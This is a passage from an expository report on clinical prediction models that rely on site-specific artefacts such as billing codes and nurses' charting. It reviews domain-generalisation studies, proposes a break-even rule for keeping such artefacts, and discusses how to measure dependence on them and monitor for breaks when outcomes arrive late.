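Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested discarding features more broadly in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They studied 16 tabular prediction tasks, including diabetes, hospital deaths, income and voting. For each task, they sorted the features by their causal relation to the outcome, then compared models on new groups of people, such as those from other places or backgrounds.

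For diabetes, the researchers classed education, sex and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They classed obesity and diet as arguable causes, since diabetes can also change a person's weight and eating habits. If causal relationships are the ones that carry over to new settings, models that use only causes should lose less accuracy there.

In all 16 tasks, models using every feature were the most accurate on both familiar and new groups, within the margin of error. Their accuracy generally fell no more on new groups than that of the causal models. In seven tasks, the models using only clear causes did little beyond predicting the more common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks with features that were clearly effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causes improved accuracy on new groups, even though models using effects alone sometimes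 did extremely badly on those groups. IRM and four related methods were no better than ordinary models trained on the clear and arguable causes.

This is strong evidence against discarding every feature that isn't a known cause. It is weaker evidence against discarding unstable features, because Nastl and Hardt sorted features by causal role, not by whether their relation to the outcome changed. High blood pressure, for example, is an effect of diabetes, but it may indicate diabetes equally well in every group. For hospital deaths, they classed only 5 of 7,491 features as clear causes, so the causal model also left out a lot of information that may have been stable.

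The size of the shift matters too. In theory, causal models have the smallest error under the worst possible change in the features, but they can do worse than other models under ordinary changes. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best results only when the shift was strong. The reversal in the coloured digits is a strong shift, but most differences between the groups in their 16 tasks probably are not.

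Nastl and Hardt name two medical problems where earlier research suggests that causal methods may help. One is predicting which pneumonia patients would die if treated outside hospital, which the 1997 pneumonia model couldn't predict. The other is predicting hospital deaths when the record system changes, as it did in Boston in 2008. In both cases, someone can identify in advance which process changes.

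### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Other comparisons also favour ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization In Clinical Settings* reports no significant gains from eight such methods on medical images and clinical time series.

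Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that harmful shortcuts seem rare because the benchmarks fail to expose them. If models gained accuracy in training from a shortcut that fails elsewhere, the models most accurate in training should do worse at new sites. On most of the leading benchmarks, these models do better, so the researchers conclude that the datasets can't show whether a method protects against shortcuts. They recommend datasets built around natural disruptions, such as a pandemic.

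Average accuracy can also hide failures on part of the test data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for subsets of images on which models with higher training-site accuracy did worse. They found such subsets in several benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test images. Because they searched for exactly this pattern, their results show that the failures exist but not how often a particular hospital would encounter them. Still, a good average at a new site does not rule out harm to a large group of patients.

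The coloured digits have the opposite weakness, since their shift is extreme and unusually simple. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) classes them among the easier cases, where the unstable signal is simple and changes strongly, and predicts that subtle changes spread over many features will be harder. Results also depend on the amount of data. In one version of the digits, with 500 training images, IRM was 10 points less accurate than a greyscale model. With 2,000 images, IRM was only 2 points less accurate than the greyscale model, and ordinary training was within 3 points of it.

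Results also depend on which sites are used for training. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), adding a site where the relation between colour and label was already reversed brought the methods' worst results much closer to their typical ones, but adding another site with the usual relation did not. A model trained on data in which a billing code changed meaning once may therefore handle the next change better than one trained at many hospitals with the same billing rule.

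### Newer methods for sites without labels

Recent work addresses some of these weaknesses, mostly outside medicine. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) deals with new sites that have very little unlabelled data. Most existing methods did poorly in its tests, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper attributes this partly to making inputs from different sites look alike, which can match backgrounds or colours instead of the features that matter. Its own method, which trains for a range of plausible new sites, beat ordinary training by 6.6 points on coloured digits and by 38.9 and 49.5 points on two photograph benchmarks.

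Errors in provisional labels can also accumulate as a model retrains on them. *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch* (2026) reports a way to find the more reliable labels by checking how often the model's prediction for an image switches during training. On one image dataset, 97.6% of the labels that switched most were wrong, compared with 7.8% of those that switched least. Confidence alone was a poorer guide, since 93% of steady high-confidence predictions were correct, compared with 71% of unsteady ones. But a steady prediction can still be wrong if it relies on a shortcut, so this check doesn't replace a stable feature.

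*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) instead has the user mark in a causal diagram which processes may change. For the digits, the user marks the process that assigns colour, and the algorithm looks for the classifier with the best worst-case performance under that assumption. A hospital could use such a method when its staff know that a billing rule is about to change but not how. The method would offer little protection against changes that nobody marked.

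## When a site-specific artefact stays reliable: the cases compared

Someone can mark a process as likely to change only if they know what links the artefact to the outcome and who or what could break that link. The earlier cases differ widely on both points. Some entries below are judgements, because few of the studies looked at how staff learn about a change.

| Artefact | What links it to the outcome | What can change the link | Would anyone announce the change? | Does using the model alter it? | What a failure costs |
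|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks of the hospital in chest X-rays | Different pneumonia rates at the hospitals in the data | A new mix of hospitals or patients | Rarely | Unlikely | Missed pneumonia and false alarms |
| Scanner and stain differences | Different patients on different machines | A new scanner, new software or a new staining recipe | A purchase, yes; small adjustments, often not | No | Missed cancers and wrong referrals |
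| Noise in Alzheimer's recordings | Recording conditions that differed between ill and healthy people | Recording everyone the same way | No, and the link breaks on the first day of use | No | Diagnoses little better than guesses |
| Temperature in gas-sensor calibration | Local weather and pollution that vary together | A move, a new season or a new source of pollution | A move, yes; new pollution, rarely | No | Wrong pollution readings |
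| Noise pattern of a camera sensor | Manufacturing differences between pixels | Phone software that adds a shared pattern | The update, yes; its effect on the noise, no | No | A false accusation |
| Hour of a laboratory test | Doctors' suspicions and ward routines | New rounds, guidelines or habits | New rounds, usually; habits, no | Possibly, if doctors learn that an order raises the score | Sick patients with low predicted risks |
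| Nurses' extra charting | Nurses' worry | Charting rules, staffing and automatic notes | Rules, yes; short staffing, no | Yes, because alerts can change both charting and outcomes | Missed deterioration or needless alarms |
| Item numbers in record software | The software's own numbering | A new record system | Yes, well in advance | No | A sudden loss of accuracy |
| Diagnosis codes | Coders' reading of the notes, under payment rules | Coders, insurers, hospitals and coding software | New code books, yes; habits, no | Yes, where the score sets payment | Wrong payments and wrong risks |

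Hospitals announce purchases and new rules, but habits change without notice. People can also react to the model, whereas physical artefacts don't. Even a long-lasting link can be dangerous to rely on. For example, the camera's noise pattern is the most durable artefact in the table, but an error could send the wrong person to prison.

### Six conditions and the cases that strain them

Ideally, an artefact would meet six conditions before anyone relied on it:

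- Someone knows what causes it.
- It will last for as long as the model is in use.
- The model has it before anyone knows the outcome.
- Nobody gains by altering it.
- Staff can detect a break quickly.
- A fallback model without it exists.

The Alzheimer's recordings show why it matters to know what causes an artefact. Nobody found out what differed between the recordings of ill and healthy people, so nobody could say where else the difference would occur. But knowing the cause isn't enough to make an artefact reliable. Examiners understood the noise in camera sensors well, yet some phones still produced false matches, probably because their software had added a second pattern with a different cause.

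The Boston hospital's item numbers support the condition that an artefact's link to the outcome must last, because models that used them lost accuracy when the hospital replaced the software. CONCERN, the warning system built on nurses' charting, is harder to reconcile with that condition. Charting rules and staffing change often, yet the trial found fewer deaths with a model trained on records from before the pandemic. The link can therefore weaken, as long as it stays strong enough for the model to beat the fallback.

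Diagnosis codes that coders enter after discharge plainly fail the condition about timing. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious failure. An order for a blood culture may already be in the record when the model runs, so using it is not a leak, but it shows that a doctor already suspects an infection. The paper cites a study of Epic's first sepsis model in which the AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, which is no better than chance.

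CONCERN, too, only just meets this condition, because it depends on a nurse having already noticed something. It can still help, since the doctor who sees the icon may not know what the nurse knows. The signal therefore has to reach the person who will act on it before that person has the same information, even if a colleague already has it.

When payment depends on codes, people have a reason to alter them, and Medicare's risk scores rose where private plans had this incentive. Software may now be speeding up such changes. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US government's audit office (GAO), reports that tools suggesting codes to human coders are already widely used, and that newer ones may assign codes on their own. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, insurers and providers in one working group agreed that hospitals and doctors were coding more intensively as AI note-taking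 spread.

Insurers and hospitals disagree about what the increase means. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* describes an analysis of anaemia from blood loss around childbirth. At the hospitals where the diagnosis grew fastest, its rate rose from 3% to 15% between 2022 and early 2025, while the transfusion rate rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%. The association represents insurers, who pay these bills, and the figures don't prove that the codes are wrong, because many anaemic patients don't need a transfusion. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to insurers' own coding, which a federal advisory commission linked to $40 billion in Medicare overpayments. A model that uses the code can fail whichever side is right, because a code given to five times as many patients is unlikely to indicate the same risk as before.

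Nurses can also gain by altering what they chart, since extra entries may bring a doctor sooner. CONCERN still worked, perhaps because nurses who want a doctor are usually worried, and the developers want to detect that worry. An incentive reduces reliability most when it changes the artefact without any change in the patient.

After a gas sensor is moved, it may read too high for years because nobody can detect the break without putting a reference monitor beside it. In Boston the break was obvious, but most models didn't recover quickly even with yearly retraining. The time it takes to repair a model therefore matters as much as the time it takes to detect the break.

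Boston also had an excellent fallback in the models that used items grouped by experts. The gas sensors have no fallback, because leaving temperature out of the calibration would also remove the correction for heat. Users therefore have to recalibrate the sensors after a move.

The timing condition is the strictest, since a model can't use information that doesn't exist yet. The others are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, an artefact that lasts only a year may be worth using if staff would notice within a week that it had stopped being reliable.

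### A break-even rule

Suppose a hospital can choose between two versions of a model, one with the artefact and one without. A simple rule is to keep the artefact if

g × T > l × d + c.

Here g is the monthly gain from the artefact while the link holds, and T is the number of months until the link breaks. After the break, l is the monthly loss and d is the number of months until staff detect the problem. If repair is slow, d should run until the faulty model is out of use. Both g and l are relative to the version of the model without the artefact. The cost of repair is c, in the same units as the gains and losses.

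In an invented case, an artefact adds 20 correct decisions a month for 36 months, a gain of 720. Once the artefact stops being reliable, the model makes 150 fewer correct decisions a month than a version without it, until staff detect the problem. Repair adds no further loss. The loss reaches 720 after 4.8 months, so the hospital should keep the artefact if staff would detect the problem sooner than that, and remove it if they would take longer. The loss would be 300 if detection took two months and 900 if it took six.

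When repair is free, the rule becomes T/d > l/g. In the invented hospital at the start of this report, using the billing code lowered the average squared error by 0.028 before the rule change and raised it by 0.051 afterwards. This makes l/g about 1.8, so the link has to last more than about 1.8 months for every month that a break would go unnoticed. If billing rules changed once a year, the hospital would have about six and a half months to notice a break.

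In Boston, a random forest given raw item numbers did worse than one given grouped items, even when the test included both record systems. This makes g negative, so there is no reason to keep the raw numbers, however long they stay reliable.

The rule counts all decisions equally, although a missed case of sepsis is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. A hospital can weight the decisions differently, but a total still doesn't show which patients gain and which lose. For instance, if the artefact is the absence of a test, patients who see doctors often may gain while those who can't get an appointment lose.

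The calculation also treats T as known. Suppose the link is equally likely to last 6 months or 66. The average is still 36 months, and with a two-month delay the average net gain is still 420 correct decisions. But the result is either a net loss of 180 or a net gain of 1,020, so the hospital has an even chance of doing harm. Few hospitals have seen enough breaks to estimate T well. Using the model may also shorten T if its alerts change the behaviour it relies on, as they could with nurses' charting.

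Real breaks can also be gradual. A slow change in coding causes a small loss at first, which favours keeping the artefact, but a small loss takes longer to detect. If staff never detect it, d extends until the hospital retires the model.

### Measuring dependence before deployment

To estimate g and l, developers have to find out how much the model depends on the artefact. Four tests help, and for the invented billing code three of them give quite different numbers:

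| Test on the invented hospital's data | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Original model, old billing rule | 0.062 |
| Model trained without the code | 0.090 |
| Original model, with the code scrambled | 0.118 |
| Original model, with the new billing rule simulated | 0.141 |

Developers can estimate g by training a model with and without the artefact and comparing the results. The difference can be small even when the model relies heavily on local routine, because other inputs may carry the same information. A model that loses the hour of a blood test may still have the ward and the number of earlier tests. Developers can also train a model on the artefact alone. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did something close to this, using their administrative data to predict deaths, long stays (AUC 0.82) and readmission within 30 days (AUC 0.71).

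Yang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from any one such comparison. If researchers drop all predictions made after a doctor orders a test, they also change which patients remain and how many of them have the outcome. These changes alone can lower the AUC. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several markers of suspicion, such as a note, an order or a treatment, and reporting how many of the orders were routine.

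Scrambling means shuffling the artefact's values among patients and running the model without retraining it. This measures how much the trained model relies on the artefact, but it is a poor estimate of g or l. In the table, it makes the code look twice as valuable as it is, because the model still relies on the code after its values become random. It also understates the damage from the new billing rule, which gives many more patients the code. With several inputs, scrambling can create impossible patients, such as a man with a childbirth code, and we learn little about real changes from errors on those patients.

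Testing on later periods exposes a model to real changes. Nestor's team found a drop in performance in Boston that a random split of the same records had mostly hidden. Dockès and colleagues recommend also holding out whole sites, scoring each one separately, and reporting the variation and the worst result. Pooling patients can hide a bad site, and it can inflate the score, as it did for the pneumonia detectors. These tests cover only the kinds of change already in the data.

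For other changes, developers can simulate the new process. In the invented hospital, they could copy last year's records, attach the code to 450 of the 900 well patients, and see the error more than double before any clerk changed anything.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated the weakening of a predictor, using a survey on mental health in the technology industry. Their model predicted whether respondents had sought treatment, and relied heavily on whether they said their condition interfered with work. The researchers inferred a causal diagram from the data, fitted an equation to each variable and generated artificial respondents. They then weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps, as if more people were treating themselves instead of seeking treatment.

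The model's precision began at 0.78 and fell below the researchers' limit of 0.70 when the link was about 35% weaker. That estimate is rough, since its 95% interval over 50 repetitions ran from 21% to 44%. It also depends on simple equations and on a diagram that nobody could check against the truth for this survey. Still, a hospital could use such an estimate to decide how large a change in practice should trigger a review.

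### Detecting a break when outcomes arrive late

Many hospitals and companies monitor a model's inputs because these are available immediately, while the outcomes it predicts may take months. This works when a process change alters the inputs, as the new billing rule would.

But a link can also change while the inputs stay the same. In the survey simulation, standard monitors did not reliably raise an alarm as the precision fell. One raised occasional alarms, but these were unrelated to the size of the change.

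Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested the same problem on 590,540 online purchases, some of them fraudulent. Three monitors tracked the inputs, the model's scores and its confidence, without using outcomes. Together they detected every change that affected the inputs. Solozobov then left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate, which cut the recorded fraud rate to 0.2% in the final month. The monitors gave exactly the same readings as with no change.

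That result was certain in advance, since identical inputs produce identical readings, but it shows that a monitor receiving only inputs and predictions cannot detect a change that affects neither. Some software tries to estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. This assumes that the outcome still occurs in 47% of cases with a predicted risk of 47%, which is no longer true once the link breaks. Solozobov concludes that periodic checks against true outcomes are unavoidable.

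Delayed outcomes can also make performance estimates misleading. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate from the outcomes received so far is merely out of date if neither the delay nor the choice of cases depends on the model or the outcome. Otherwise it is biased. Suppose a model predicts death within 30 days of admission. A week after 1,000 patients are admitted, 40 have died. Those deaths are the only outcomes known so far, so the apparent death rate is 100%. The hospital has to wait until 30 days have passed for the whole group. A different bias arises if doctors test only the patients the model flags, because the infections it misses may never be counted.

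Hospitals can shorten the wait by reviewing a random sample of recent cases. In the invented hospital, a doctor could examine the charts of 50 patients who have the billing code. About 24 would be ill under the old rule and about 8 under the new one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This review needs far fewer patients than measuring the AUC, which can leave a small hospital uncertain even after a year. It works only if someone has identified the link to check, which is another reason to measure dependence before deployment.

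*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for formal statistical tests, noting that clinicians often check by hand and at irregular intervals. Tests of outcomes become harder to interpret when the model changes what happens to patients. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test of whether predictions are changing the outcomes they predict. The test uses a fixed number of cases, and an organisation can repeat it at intervals because the answer may change.

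### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Better studies could settle some disputes about artefacts, such as how long charting habits last or how quickly hospitals notice a change. One of the most basic open questions is how many failures at new hospitals come from differences in how sites work and how many from avoidable errors such as overfitting and data leakage. Lasko and colleagues argue that site differences probably cause many of the failures, but they know of no experiment that compares the two causes. If avoidable errors cause most failures, removing artefacts will fix few of them.

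Other disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on the numbers, because people want different things from a model. A hospital that wants to know which patients will deteriorate tonight can use any signal that predicts it there tonight. For prediction, Dockès and colleagues advise against removing signals merely because they are not causal. A high temperature helps to identify an illness whether it is a cause or a consequence, but a researcher who wants to prevent the illness needs to know which it is.

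Lasko's group wants both kinds of knowledge, so it proposes separate models of disease and of care. It also values the artefacts because a model of how each hospital records its patients might show how care differs between hospitals and where it is inefficient, although the group accepts that direct observation would probably answer those questions better.

Which of two models performs better can depend on what they are used for. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares a model trained to recognise low haemoglobin, the blood measurement that defines anaemia, with one trained to predict which patients would be diagnosed with anaemia within five years. The first model's AUC was 0.08 higher than the second's for recognising low haemoglobin at the start of the study, but 0.06 lower for predicting a later diagnosis. A clinic looking for undiagnosed anaemia should therefore prefer the first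 model, while an insurer forecasting diagnoses should prefer the second. Data on more patients would make both figures more precise, but would not make either model the right choice for both users.
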